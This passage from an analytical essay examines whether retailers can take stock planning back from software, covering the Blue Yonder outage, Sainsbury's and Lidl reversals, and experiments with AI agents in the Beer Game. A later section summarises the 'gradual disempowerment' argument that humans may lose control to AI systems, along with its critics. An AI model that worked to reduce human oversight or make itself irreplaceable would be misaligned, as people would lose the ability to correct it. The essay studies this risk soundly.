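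Other customers had easier tasks to replace. Starbucks used the software to schedule staff and record their hours, at 11,000 North American shops according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that Starbucks told shop managers to use manual workarounds and could process payroll again by the following Tuesday, five days after the attack. Each manager can write down the hours of a couple of dozen colleagues separately, whereas a depot has to share out one stock of goods among all its shops. Sainsbury's, a larger rival of Morrisons, said it had contingency processes but did not describe them.

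Outsourcing has some advantages in an emergency. Morrisons' own network was not under attack, so its staff could start on a workaround at once, and its software for long-life and frozen goods was unaffected. But a customer cannot repair a supplier's system and has to wait while the supplier's engineers help other customers too. This can happen without an attack. The bookseller Waterstones told Publishers Weekly that a new element released by Blue Yonder's engineers had destabilised the system at its distribution hub, and that deliveries suffered until the engineers corrected the mistake.

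Contracts may compensate a customer for some of this, but Martin told the committee that technology providers generally bear no legal liability for the harm their failures cause further down the chain. A retailer that rents its planning software therefore needs its own copy of its sales and stock records, in a form it can read without the supplier. Morrisons went further and built a new warehouse management system (The Grocer, *Morrisons builds new warehouse management system after Blue Yonder cyberattack*).

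## Sainsbury's in 2004 and Lidl in 2018: retailers that chose to go back

M&S and Co-op returned to their software as soon as they could, so their experience shows only how a firm copes without it temporarily. Cases where managers chose to withdraw a system and go back to people or an older system are a better test of whether a firm would stay with the alternative. Two large grocers provide well-known examples. The British chain Sainsbury's announced in October 2004 that it was writing off much of its new automation and hiring 3,000 people for its shops. The German discounter Lidl abandoned a new merchandise system in July 2018, after seven years of work, and went back to its old one.

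Neither firm seems to have handed ordering back to planners. Sainsbury's went back to having people move and find stock, and Lidl replaced newer software with older software.

### Full stockrooms and empty shelves

Sir Peter Davis became chief executive of Sainsbury's in 2000 with plans to spend £3 billion on its supply chain, IT and infrastructure, according to The Independent. The money paid for four fully automated warehouses, which cost £100m each, compared with about £25m for a standard depot. The warehouses kept breaking down, and one box of the wrong size could stop everything. Depots supplied the wrong shops or delivered at the wrong times.

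Goods also went missing after they had arrived. The Independent's *Sainsbury's unveils £2.5bn rescue plan* reports that Sainsbury's wrote off £80m of stock, much of which had rotted at the back of shops because managers did not know it was there. The company's explanation also includes surplus non-food goods, so forgotten food was probably only part of the £80m.

Software that follows the order-up-to rule cannot correct this problem, because it subtracts all the stock a shop holds, including stock that customers cannot reach. In the first worked example, the rule keeps 499 units on hand and on order. If 200 of them sit unnoticed in a stockroom, only 299 can reach a customer. That is three days' sales, and deliveries take four days, so the shelf keeps running out while the records show plenty of stock. A person who looks in the stockroom can fix this without changing any orders.

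Sainsbury's conceded in its *Business Review* (2004) that availability was worse than before its big changes. It had divided customers and products into so many groups that it needed a supply chain too complex to run at full scale. It also estimated that shops could solve about half their availability problems themselves.

### People working around the machines

The 3,000 recruits worked out to six or seven for each of the company's 461 supermarkets. Sainsbury's also kept open one depot it had planned to close, reopened another at Buntingford for Christmas, and sent people to help in the automated depots where systems were failing.

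Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's Dumps Inefficient Systems* reported that the company would stop using its automated supply chain system and manage stock levels manually. In practice, the company kept its automated depots running and, by May 2005, had stabilised them by "over-riding some of the systems with manual solutions", according to Sainsbury's *Final Results* (2005). The depots were handling close to the planned volume, but at a higher cost than the company had expected in 2000. Sainsbury's *Interim Results* (2005) put the volume at about two million cases a week, roughly double the year before. Justin King, who succeeded Davis, had said that the automation would never work as originally envisaged, and in a sense he was right, because it still needed people alongside it.

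Some of the systems that staff overrode may have allocated goods to shops. But Sainsbury's never said that buyers or shop managers had gone back to setting order quantities themselves. In October 2004 it slowed its other IT projects and gave priority to forecasting and scheduling systems, which suggests that it wanted to improve its planning software rather than use less of it.

The recovery was quick. In shops that had adopted new working practices, the number of products out of stock fell by about 75%. Sainsbury's changed many things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra staff alone. It simplified its range, accepted more waste and offered every employee a bonus based on availability and service. It also cut the time depots took to turn round a shop's order from 48 hours to 24.

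The faster turnaround could have had a large effect by itself. In the first worked example, the forecast error over four days has a standard deviation of 60 units, which means 30 units for a single day if the days are independent. Suppose the turnaround time is the whole lead time:

- Two-day lead time: standard deviation 30 × √2 ≈ 42 units, so 95% availability needs a safety stock of 1.645 × 42 ≈ 70 units
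- One-day lead time: standard deviation 30 units, so the same 70 units are 2.33 standard deviations, enough for 99% availability

The product runs out on 1% of days instead of 5%, a drop of 80%, with no change in who decides the orders. Real shops are more complicated, but the example shows why the recovery is poor evidence that people manage stock better than software.

It was also expensive. Underlying operating profit at the supermarkets fell from £564m to £321m in the year to March 2005. Price cuts explain part of the fall, and the company reported higher spending on waste, the supply chain, shop labour and bonuses.

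### What the write-off measured

Sainsbury's' *Interim Results* (2004) gives the expected cost of the whole review:

| Item | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| IT systems | £145m |
| Automated depot equipment | £119m |
| Stock | £77m |
| Property | £98m |
| Reorganisation and other staff costs | £90m |
| Other | £21m |
| Total | £550m |

The total later rose to about £560m. Most of it was money that Sainsbury's had already spent, rather than a new cost of going back. A write-off records that an asset is worth less than the accounts say, and the company expected only about £100m of the cost to be in cash. The £119m for depot equipment was only about 30% of the £400m that the four warehouses cost, by The Independent's figures, which fits with the decision to keep using them.

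Sainsbury's expected to spend another £200m over two years repairing and completing its IT and supply chain, and it had to pay the extra staff every year. A manager making the decision should compare these future costs with those of the failing system and ignore the write-off. In practice, few chief executives want to announce a write-off, but it was probably easier for King because the spending had been Davis's idea.

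Sainsbury's could not have switched its old software back on. Watson reported in The Grocer at the time that the company had replaced almost every IT system over three years. But it still had some of its old depots, and it still had work that new recruits could learn quickly. Sainsbury's could fix its problems within months by hiring people to find cases of beans in a stockroom, but a firm that wanted its ordering skills back could not hire for them as quickly, because deciding how many cases to buy takes far more training.

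### Taking back the IT department

Sainsbury's had also outsourced its IT to the consultancy Accenture. In May 2005 its own IT team had only 25 people, and it planned to expand the team to 50. That October it decided to end the contract. Its *Final Results* (2006) reports that Sainsbury's completed the transfer six months later, taking over the equipment, the contracts with other suppliers and about 470 staff. The move cost £63m, which the company expected to recover in less than two years.

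Sainsbury's did reverse its decision, and quickly, but it did not have to relearn anything because the 470 people who already did the work became its employees. A firm that has delegated its ordering to software has no such group to take over, because a software supplier employs engineers rather than several hundred people who order groceries.

Sainsbury's remained open to automation after its return to manpower. By the end of March 2006, as well as adding staff, it had given shop workers a handheld system that showed stock and sales as they changed and helped them decide what to restock. By 2024 it was a customer of Blue Yonder, the supplier whose outage hit Morrisons.

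### Lidl's seven-year project

A merchandise management system records what a retailer buys, holds and sells, and connects its suppliers, warehouses and shops. Lidl had built its own, called Wawi. Computer Weekly's *Lidl dumps €500m SAP project* describes Wawi as a tangle of modules that stored the same product data more than once and had gaps between them. In 2011 Lidl began to replace it with eLWIS, a system based on standard retail software from the German company SAP.

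The project looked successful for years. In *World's largest SAP Retail project on the SAP HANA platform*, the consultancy KPS, which helped build eLWIS, announced a pilot in 100 Austrian shops. The system went live in Austria in May 2015, and SAP (2015) said that Lidl's other subsidiaries would follow. The plan covered 10,000 shops and more than 140 logistics sites. A year later, Lidl's technology chief, Alexander Sonnenmoser, said in a KPS article on Bdaily (2016) that the platform was making the company "fit for the future".

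Sonnenmoser left in May 2017, and Lidl stopped the project in July 2018. *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it* (2018), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, quotes a letter to staff in which Lidl's head, Jesper Hoyer, said that the company could not reach its original goals at an acceptable cost. About 1,000 employees and hundreds of consultants had worked on eLWIS. The €500 million figure comes from the German press. RetailDetail credits the newspaper Handelsblatt, and Computable cites the trade paper Lebensmittel Zeitung. Neither Lidl nor SAP had confirmed the figure when the cancellation was first reported, so it is best read as an estimate.

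### Purchase prices and retail prices

Most reports blame the way Lidl values its stock. Lidl uses the price it paid for the goods, while SAP's standard retail software used the price customers pay. If a shop holds 1,000 jars that cost Lidl €0.60 each and sell for €1.00, Lidl's method values them at €600 and SAP's at €1,000.

| | Value at purchase price | Value at retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Before a price cut | €600 | €1,000 |
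| After Lidl cuts the price to €0.80 | €600 | €800 |

Under the second method, every price change alters the value of the stock, so the software has to record a €200 loss that does not exist under the first. Lidl refused to change its method, so the project team adapted the software. Costs rose and performance fell as this and other adaptations accumulated. Jean-Claude Flury of an SAP users' group argued that a company that wants standard software has to adapt its processes to it.

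Valuation alone seems insufficient to explain a failure this large. An accountant could have identified the difference in 2011, and the shop has 1,000 jars under either method, so the order-up-to rule gives the same order. The blog of MRPeasy, a software vendor, relays a different explanation from the regional newspaper Heilbronner Stimme: eLWIS could not cope with countries where Lidl's turnover was high. The two explanations are compatible if the adaptations made the software slow.

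### The old system was still running

According to the same blog, Lidl had introduced eLWIS only in Austria, Northern Ireland and the United States. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but if it is right, Wawi must still have been running in Lidl's other countries, including its largest markets. Going back to Wawi therefore required no change in most of the company's shops and warehouses. The product data were current, and the people who maintained Wawi were still doing so. Lidl had also written the program itself, so it did not need a supplier's permission or help to develop it further.

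This made Lidl's decision much easier than the loss of €500m suggests. It would have been far harder a few years after a complete roll-out. Firms stop updating a system once nobody uses it, so a saved copy of the old software is no substitute for keeping it in use somewhere. If a fifth of the products change every year, 36% of the old system's entries are out of date after two years, and the firm would also have to find the programmers.

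Austria would be a better test, because its shops had used eLWIS for three years and their staff would have had to get used to Wawi again, though they would still have been moving from one program to another. Nothing suggests that Lidl's planners had more say over quantities under Wawi than under eLWIS, or that how either system handled orders was a reason for the decision.

An insider told Handelsblatt that "we are practically starting from scratch". That was probably true of the modernisation, since Lidl still had the system whose limits had worried it in 2011. Discount Retail Consulting's *Germany* (2024) reported that Lidl was building another replacement, this time with its parent company's IT division and a German software firm. The new system would run largely on the group's own cloud and be ready in about two years. If this account is accurate, Lidl went back to Wawi only until it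 could build a successor that it controlled. The parent company has continued to automate physical work. Retail-News' *Schwarz Gruppe treibt Automatisierung und E-Mobilität in der Logistik voran* (2026) reports that it presented robots, autonomous lorries and automated picking of food orders in September 2026.

### Returns that might never make the news

Both companies went back early. Sainsbury's had used its automated depots for a few years at most, and Lidl had introduced eLWIS in only a small part of its business. A firm that returned to human ordering after relying on algorithms for 10 or 15 years would be a much stronger test of whether firms can take planning back, because by then most of its planners would have left or forgotten how to do the work. AccComp went back late enough to face that problem, but it did not do so by choice.

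A retailer that abandoned its planning software after many years could easily escape notice. Outsiders know about Sainsbury's and Lidl largely because of the sums involved, and an old system costs almost nothing to write off. Suppose a retailer spends £140m on planning software and spreads the cost evenly over seven years. If it abandons the software after three years, it has to report a loss of £80m and explain it to shareholders. After seven years the software has no value in the accounts, so the retailer can drop it without reporting a loss.

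The change might also be too gradual for anyone to announce. Managers could let planners approve orders for fresh food one year and for promotions the next, and describe each step as an improvement to the process. Software suppliers publicise new customers but have no reason to mention those that leave.

Late returns may also be rare because few managers want to remove a system that works. Systems that fail badly tend to fail early, so those that survive for ten years mostly work. Other managers may want to go back but no longer have the staff. Company announcements are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but interviews with planners might be, much as interviews with accountants uncovered the problem at AccComp.

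## AI agents as planners: what the 2026 experiments show

Older planning systems leave some work to people because they can use only certain kinds of data. Suppose a supplier emails that its factory will be shut until the 14th, but it could send a larger pack size sooner. An order-up-to program can't use this email until somebody works out how it changes the lead time and quantity and enters the numbers. An AI agent can read the email, recalculate the order, ask another supplier for a price and write a note explaining the change.

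Most of the practice planners still get comes from exceptions like this. If a team had kept 20% of its former practice and an agent then took over three quarters of the remaining work, the earlier calculation implies that the team would have 13% of its experience left after five years instead of 27%.

### Four agents run a beer supply chain

The most detailed test of agents as planners uses the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each supplying the one before it. Every week, each player decides only how much to order. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot yet fill, and they share the goal of keeping the total cost low. They cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive. Human teams tend to produce the bullwhip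 effect, with the largest swings in orders at the factory.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents. Customers wanted 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each game lasted 25 weeks, and the researchers ran each set-up 30 times. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 classes who had played under the same conditions.

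Older models did badly. GPT-4o mini had roughly double the students' costs, and two other models broke the rules for placing orders more than a quarter of the time. Newer models that reason before they answer did much better. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% compared with the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77%. The best set-up, which gave Qwen better instructions, shared data and a spending limit, cut costs by 80%, so most of the saving came from the choice of model.

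Sharing sales data with the agents lowered costs, but more data did not help every model. When a coordinating program told every agent what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% for Qwen and 18% for GPT-5 mini. Five weeks of sales history with an analysis of its fluctuations helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the latest figure alone. Giving an agent everything a human planner would want to see could therefore make its orders worse.

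### Different orders in identical games

A firm cannot run the same year 30 times and average the results, so the spread matters as much as the average. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost. The figures for the spending limit come from the percentage reductions that Long and colleagues report.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Spread |
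|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The students' average cost is about 5,900 when calculated from the saving reported for GPT-5 mini and 6,900 when calculated from Qwen's, so the percentages are approximate. On either figure, GPT-5 mini's average cost was lower than the students', but its worst game cost far more than a typical student game.

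Customers bought the same quantities in every game, so the differences between games came from the agents. These differences were small at the retailer, larger at each step towards the factory, and larger in later weeks than in early ones. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week.

The researchers tried asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. This did not make the orders steadier, which suggests that the model lacked a sound method rather than making occasional slips. Long and colleagues found that agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods that were already on their way. Suppose an agent orders for a wholesaler that is 10 units short, and deliveries take four weeks. The agent should order 10 extra units once, but if it ignores what is already on order, it will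 order 10 extra every week until the first delivery arrives, 40 in all. Using the most common of 100 answers would not help if they all contained this mistake. The order-up-to rule avoids it by subtracting stock on order.

A spending limit stops the worst of these errors. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at the equivalent of twice what customers would buy. The cap reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, though in another test a budget saved Qwen only 3%. A real firm would have to set the cap without knowing future demand. In the game, a firm that expected sales to stay at 4 units a week would have forecast total sales of 100 and set the cap at 200. Customers bought 184 units, so that cap would have left hardly any room to build up stock.

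### What further training changed

Training produced the largest improvement. The method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model play a batch of games and compares the results. If the factory's order in week 10 led to lower costs than its week-10 orders in the other games, training makes the model more likely to order that way again. The researchers trained the model on randomly generated demand and tested it on the standard pattern, so it had not just memorised the answer. Average costs fell by 40%, to 952, and no agent ordered 100 units or more in any week.

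Training helped only when all four roles trained one shared model. When each role trained its own model on its own costs, the agents did worse than untrained ones. The most successful shared version also scored each decision by the costs of the role that made it, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling the four roles' experience. In a real supply chain, those roles usually belong to separate firms, which may not want to pool their experience.

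All these models are small or dated by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably do better. The spread of results is likely to shrink faster than the practical difficulties of sharing data between firms.

### What the Beer Game leaves out

The game has one product, four firms in a line and a single change in demand. It has no spoilage, promotions or minimum orders, and the agents had no emails to read or suppliers to negotiate with. The experiment therefore tested the agents on the part of planning that older software already does well, not on handling exceptions, which is what sets agents apart from that software.

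Long and colleagues defend using students by citing research in which experienced managers got similar results in the Beer Game. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also suggests that what managers learn at work, such as which suppliers deliver late, doesn't help in the game. The order-up-to rule would have been a more demanding benchmark, and few large retailers are choosing between an AI agent and students.

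Long and colleagues left the agents in charge to the end of every game, so they did not test whether a person could take over from one. The most useful experiment for that question would have been to hand a role back to a person halfway through a game, along with whatever stock and orders the agent had left, as happens to a planner when a system fails.

### Six agents for a supermarket chain

The supermarket system *Flowr*, described earlier as an example of the proposal step, does include suppliers and exceptions. Its designers divided the work of several departments among six agents:

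- The forecasting agent predicts sales of each product in each shop.
- The inventory agent compares stock with the forecast and looks for shortages and food close to its expiry date.
- The procurement agent calculates quantities, chooses suppliers and drafts the orders.
- The supplier agent sends the orders, agrees delivery times and chases suppliers who do not reply.
- The distribution agent divides the stock among shops and plans lorry routes.
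- The exception agent watches for late deliveries and jumps in demand, and recommends a response.

One supply chain manager can supervise all six through a chat window. The manager reviews forecasts, approves purchase orders and delivery plans, and responds to alerts.

The procurement agent's instructions include a version of the order-up-to rule:

order = forecast daily demand × (lead time + safety buffer) − current stock

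The buffer is a number of days, so unless someone sets it separately for each product, two products that sell equally fast get the same safety stock even if one is much harder to forecast. The agent must also refer a product to a person if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier's reliability score exceeds 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. In a sample run, it flagged an order for avocados because a promotion had raised demand by 52%.

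The team tested only the procurement and distribution agents, using a supermarket chain's data. Managers who had done such work by hand rated the purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and the delivery plans 4.6. The routes were 16% shorter than in the manual plans. The procurement agent drafted a set of orders in a single run, a task that used to take several hours.

The shorter routes are a real gain if the lorries can keep to them. The ratings are weaker evidence, because an order that looks sensible to an experienced manager can still be too large, and this becomes clear only when the food doesn't sell. The designers left the effects on stockouts, waste and purchasing costs to future work. *Flowr* also claims to match supply to demand better across shops, but these tests did not measure that.

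The approval points formally keep a person in charge, but a manager who approves the work of six agents gets little practice at any of the jobs they do. Products referred to the manager would provide some practice, but the exception agent also recommends how to resolve the problems it finds, so the manager may only have to agree.

### Scoring how independently an agent acts

A firm that wants to limit its agents needs a way to tell how much they do alone. Trumpler and colleagues propose a score that a firm can calculate from a log of an agent's tasks:

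autonomy score = w × initiative rate + (1 − w) × (1 − consultation rate)

The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent set for itself. The consultation rate is the share for which it asked a person for information or approval. The firm chooses the weight w. If an agent completes 100 tasks, of which it set 60 for itself and consulted a person on 20, equal weights give 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.7.

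Trumpler and colleagues advise firms to set an acceptable range, adjust the agent until it stays within that range, and keep measuring, because the same agent may behave differently in use. They do not treat a high score as good or bad in itself. Where mistakes are dangerous, a firm should give more weight to consultation.

They tried the score in a ten-week version of the Beer Game, with five sets of instructions that ranged from leaving every decision to the user to acting without the user. Over 240 games, more autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor (p = 0.028) and higher costs for the retailer (p = 0.018). It had no clear effect for the other two roles. The researchers suggest that firms could give agents more freedom when planning far from the customer and keep closer control near the shops.

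This is weak evidence for a rule about real shops. The "user" was a line of code that approved every request, so consulting it could never improve a decision. The retailer's agents also filled only 29% of demand, although their goal was at least 95%. The game's setup explains part of the shortfall, because the retailer started with 16 units, customers wanted 32 in the first four weeks, and a new order took at least four weeks to arrive.

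Trumpler and colleagues intend the framework to cover an agent's whole life, including its "end-of-life", but it contains almost nothing about returning work to people and has no criterion for whether anybody could take it over. The consultation rate is the same whether a planner approves 20 requests without reading them or works out all 20 orders first. A firm could easily add a measure, such as the share of requests for which the planner wrote down a quantity before seeing the agent's. Those records would show whether planners were still practising and how their orders compared with the agent's.

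### Working systems and announcements

Microsoft gives more detail than most companies about its own use of agents, though it also sells the tools to build them. Its *Supply Chain 2.0* reports that the company has deployed more than 25 agents and applications in its supply chains and aims to run over 100 agents by the end of 2026. One simulates demand for data centre components, and another recommends how to ship goods. *AI-Driven Supply Chain*, a slide deck by Bitiukov (2026), a Microsoft director, also lists an agent for optimising fulfilment. Microsoft says the technology saves its logistics teams hundreds of hours a month. Five hundred hours would be the work of about three full-time employees, a useful but small saving for a company that supplies more than 400 data centres.

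The same page describes agents at the manufacturer Dow that check thousands of freight invoices a day for errors. Dow evidently relies on them for real work, but they do not decide what to buy. Trumpler and colleagues mention that the software company Pactum AI automates many of Walmart's negotiations with suppliers. This is closer to planning, because buyers who no longer negotiate have fewer reasons to talk to suppliers, and such conversations gave the parts retailer's buyers their advantage on new products.

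Walmart also uses AI to decide where to move stock before severe weather, according to *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026). *AI Agents E-Commerce Saves Costs at Walmart, General Mills* (Cross, 2026) describes a Walmart agent that restocks its American shops autonomously. That would be a very large case of delegation to an agent, but a short round-up on a small news site is not enough to establish it. A journalist might also use the fashionable word "agent" for an ordering program that contains no language model.

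Much of the other news concerns products and plans. Wilson (2026), in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, reported that in August 2026 Blue Yonder, whose outage had hit Morrisons, was replacing its dashboards with agents that people supervise. Retail Times' *Blue Yonder launches Agentic AI to tackle retail’s $1.2T (£880bn) stockout* (2026) covered a launch of its retail products in the same month. A launch doesn't show how many customers let the products place orders by default. The American grocer Albertsons uses an AI tool in its warehouses, but it helps staff judge whether a pallet of strawberries is good enough. Wells (2026), in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, reports that experts advise grocers to solve immediate problems like this while they prepare for agents.

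These examples suggest that agents are entering supply chains through the tasks around ordering, such as invoices, negotiation and shipping. Planners learn about suppliers through those tasks, so even before agents place any orders, firms could start to lose the knowledge they would need to take planning back.

### How agents could make it harder to go back

Planners know many things nobody has written down, such as which farmer answers the phone and which supplier delivers a day later than promised. Older software could not use this knowledge, so firms had to keep people who had it. Microsoft writes that agents are built on tasks people do today and "encode the underlying decision-making logic". Once an agent has that logic, a firm has less reason to keep the planner it came from or to make sure a successor learns it.

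Whether a planner can take over from an agent depends partly on where the agent's knowledge is stored. The procurement agent in *Flowr* has written instructions, so a planner could read the thresholds and apply them. But its designers also trained the underlying models on past orders and supplier conversations, and what the models learned is spread across millions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a manual. The remedies in the Beer Game differ in the same way. A person can keep to a spending limit after the agent has gone, but cannot take over what the model learned in training, which reduced costs more than the limit did.

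It is also hard for planners to learn from an inconsistent agent. A planner who watches an order-up-to system for a year can work out the rule, because the same figures always give the same order. If an agent orders 20 units one day and 35 the next on identical facts, there is no rule for the planner to work out, although the agent may give a fluent reason for both orders.

Firms may also lose track of what their agents do. Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents and is still drawing up a central list of who owns each one and how people use it, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Most of these probably have nothing to do with supply chains, but a firm that wants to withdraw any agent has to know which other agents and staff depend on its output. The Finnish accountants at AccComp ran into trouble with a single program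 because nobody knew all the steps it carried out.

### How agents could make it cheaper to leave

An agent with access to the old program's code and past reports could also have drafted the list of steps that AccComp's accountants lacked. A retailer could document its planning system the same way. An agent may miss a step or invent one, so somebody has to test the list against real orders.

Agents could also improve the practice exercises that a firm can build from old sales records. An agent could explain to planners why they ran out of stock, and play a supplier who calls with bad news.

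The largest savings may come from building replacement software. *Flowr* describes a prototype built mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and reports that this greatly reduced the work. A prototype is far simpler than the system that Lidl spent seven years trying to replace, and an agent cannot settle an argument about how to value stock. But if code and data conversion become cheap, a retailer that dislikes its supplier's terms can credibly threaten to leave. *Flowr*'s specially trained models also run on local machines, so an outage at a software supplier like Blue Yonder would not necessarily stop them, although an intruder in the retailer's own network still could.

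All of this helps a firm that wants different software more than one that wants its planners back. An agent might write a complete manual in an afternoon, but the firm in the earlier staffing example would still need 21 people to place 10,000 orders a day, and they would need months of practice. A manager who can get a new ordering system cheaply and within weeks may also find it harder to justify paying planners in case the firm loses the old one.

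Agents could still help people take ordering back if the agents did the clerical work and planners chose the quantities. An agent could collect the stock figures, read suppliers' emails, lay out the facts for each product and type up the order once a planner had chosen a quantity. If this cut the time for each order from a minute to 20 seconds, seven planners could do the work of 21. This would count as a return to people, provided the agent did not also suggest quantities that the planners accepted out of habit. It would suit a firm that had chosen to go back and still had its data. After a cyberattack like the one on M&S, the agent might be among the first things the firm had to switch off.

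## Does competition make delegation permanent?

AI agents may make it cheaper to change software, but a firm that wants its planners back still has to pay for them. Some researchers who study the risks of AI think competition will push firms to stop paying. Applied to ordering, the argument runs like this:

1. Delegation cuts the cost of planning or improves its results (empirical).
2. Rivals have to follow, or they lose sales to firms with lower prices and fuller shelves (empirical).
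3. Firms cut the staff and skills they no longer use (empirical).
4. Product ranges, volumes and delivery promises grow beyond what people could plan (empirical).
5. A firm that went back to human planning would therefore lose customers (partly empirical, because worse service follows from the earlier steps but the number of customers who leave does not).
6. So no single firm goes back (an inference, which assumes that managers put profit first).

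The studies of overrides suggest that firms do better when they delegate routine orders. But in the later experiment on parts, profit rose when buyers could correct the forecasts, so the most profitable arrangement may keep some people involved.

Whether rivals have to follow depends on how the saving compares with their profit margins. Suppose grocers that delegate earn 2% of sales. If human planning costs an extra 1% of sales, a grocer that plans by hand and charges the same prices earns 1%, which is poor but survivable. If it costs an extra 3%, as M&S's improvised allocation did, the grocer makes a loss. Judging whether competition makes delegation permanent requires knowing the extra cost of planning by hand with a well-practised team and good data, and none of the cases provides that figure.

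In Gartner's February survey, the firms that had exceeded their targets used AI agents significantly more than the others, including in planning. That fits the idea that delegating helps firms compete, but successful firms also have more money to spend on new technology.

Firms seem to cut the skills they no longer use. Amazon moved its buyers to other jobs, and Gartner (2026) reports that leading supply chain chiefs are retiring old roles and creating new ones centred on AI. Amazon is also the clearest example of a firm whose product range has grown too large for its planners to manage. A firm can shrink its range, as Co-op did, but it may lose customers. M&S kept its food customers by accepting more waste, so taking planning back from algorithms can reduce a firm's profit instead.

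The argument also leaves out a partial return to human planning. As suggested earlier, a firm could have human planners handle a small sample of its products, at a cost of a fraction of 1% of its profit. This is unattractive to a firm facing competition, but still feasible.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which lists supply chain optimisation among the decisions that firms will feel pressure to hand over. They argue that two things keep economies, states and cultures mostly serving people. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which gives governments and companies a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work better, that reason disappears and deliberate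 steering becomes harder.

People can lose their influence over ordering decisions without anyone seizing power. Suppose a thousand firms each employ a buyer who can refuse to deal with a supplier that mistreats its workers. Each firm has a sound commercial reason to replace its buyer with software, and its directors notice no loss of control because they can still give the software instructions. Once every firm has done this, a thousand people who might have objected no longer have any say.

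One mechanism in the paper is "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect software to take over a task, firms stop training staff to do it and students stop preparing for it, even if the software is not ready. The resulting skill shortage gives firms another reason to automate. The supply chain leaders who expect to hire fewer beginners because of AI agents may be starting this process. This can happen without full automation, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI.

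Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses in different parts of society to reinforce each other. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, as some oil states do. If it supports unemployed citizens, they depend on it more than it depends on them. The researchers think this could become effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

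*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares future AI systems to a power grid, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. M&S depended heavily on its software, yet managed for months without much of it.

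### Critics of the wider argument

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario depend on a more familiar problem, either AI systems that do not do what people want or a small group of people who end up with most of the power. If the software works as intended, its profits go to its human owners. Davidson adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow process leaves time to respond. He also doubts that a few dozen political and business leaders would let competition strip them of power when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

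Defenders of the paper reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal authority can outlast real influence. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. Critics of this example point out that people noticed English kings losing power, since it took a civil war and an execution. The defenders also think that leaders may see the danger and still go ahead, because anyone who holds back falls behind rivals in the short run.

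Davidson has the stronger argument about ownership, at least for supermarkets, because a chain that replaces all its planners still belongs to its shareholders. However, the chain may have nobody who can run it when the software fails. His point about having time to respond is weaker here, because skill loss can stay hidden, as it did at AccComp.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as protest, political conflict and changes of mind. He borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to enter. The grocers' experience suggests that a shock can push managers either way. Co-op's technology chief wanted standby systems after the attack, while M&S brought forward its next planning platform.

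### Why foresight may not be enough

Even managers who see the harm coming may have no reason to stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI although they all know that unemployed workers buy less. Each firm keeps the whole saving from a task it automates. The lost sales are spread across all the firms in the market, so it bears only a fraction of them. Two formulas give the share of tasks that firms automate:

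share each firm chooses = (saving per task − lost sales per task ÷ number of firms) ÷ difficulty of automating

share best for all firms together = (saving per task − lost sales per task) ÷ difficulty of automating

Suppose a task costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when AI does, so automating it saves £70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost wage with other income, which leaves them £70 short. They would have spent half of that £70 in this market, so the firms together lose £35 of sales. With ten firms, each loses only £3.50. If the cost of switching a task to AI rises steadily from zero for the first task to £100 for the last, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although they would each earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

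A voluntary agreement fails in this model because each firm gains by breaking it. A monopolist would stop automating at 35%, since it would bear the whole loss. The model's remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that task imposes on other firms.

The model only partly supports the competition argument. It covers lost sales but not lost skill or outages. In the basic version, a firm's best choice also does not depend on what its rivals do, so they do not force it to automate. It automates too much because other firms bear most of the cost. Fallbacks have much the same problem, since a firm that gives one up bears only part of the cost of an outage.

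### What a fallback is worth to the firm and to everyone else

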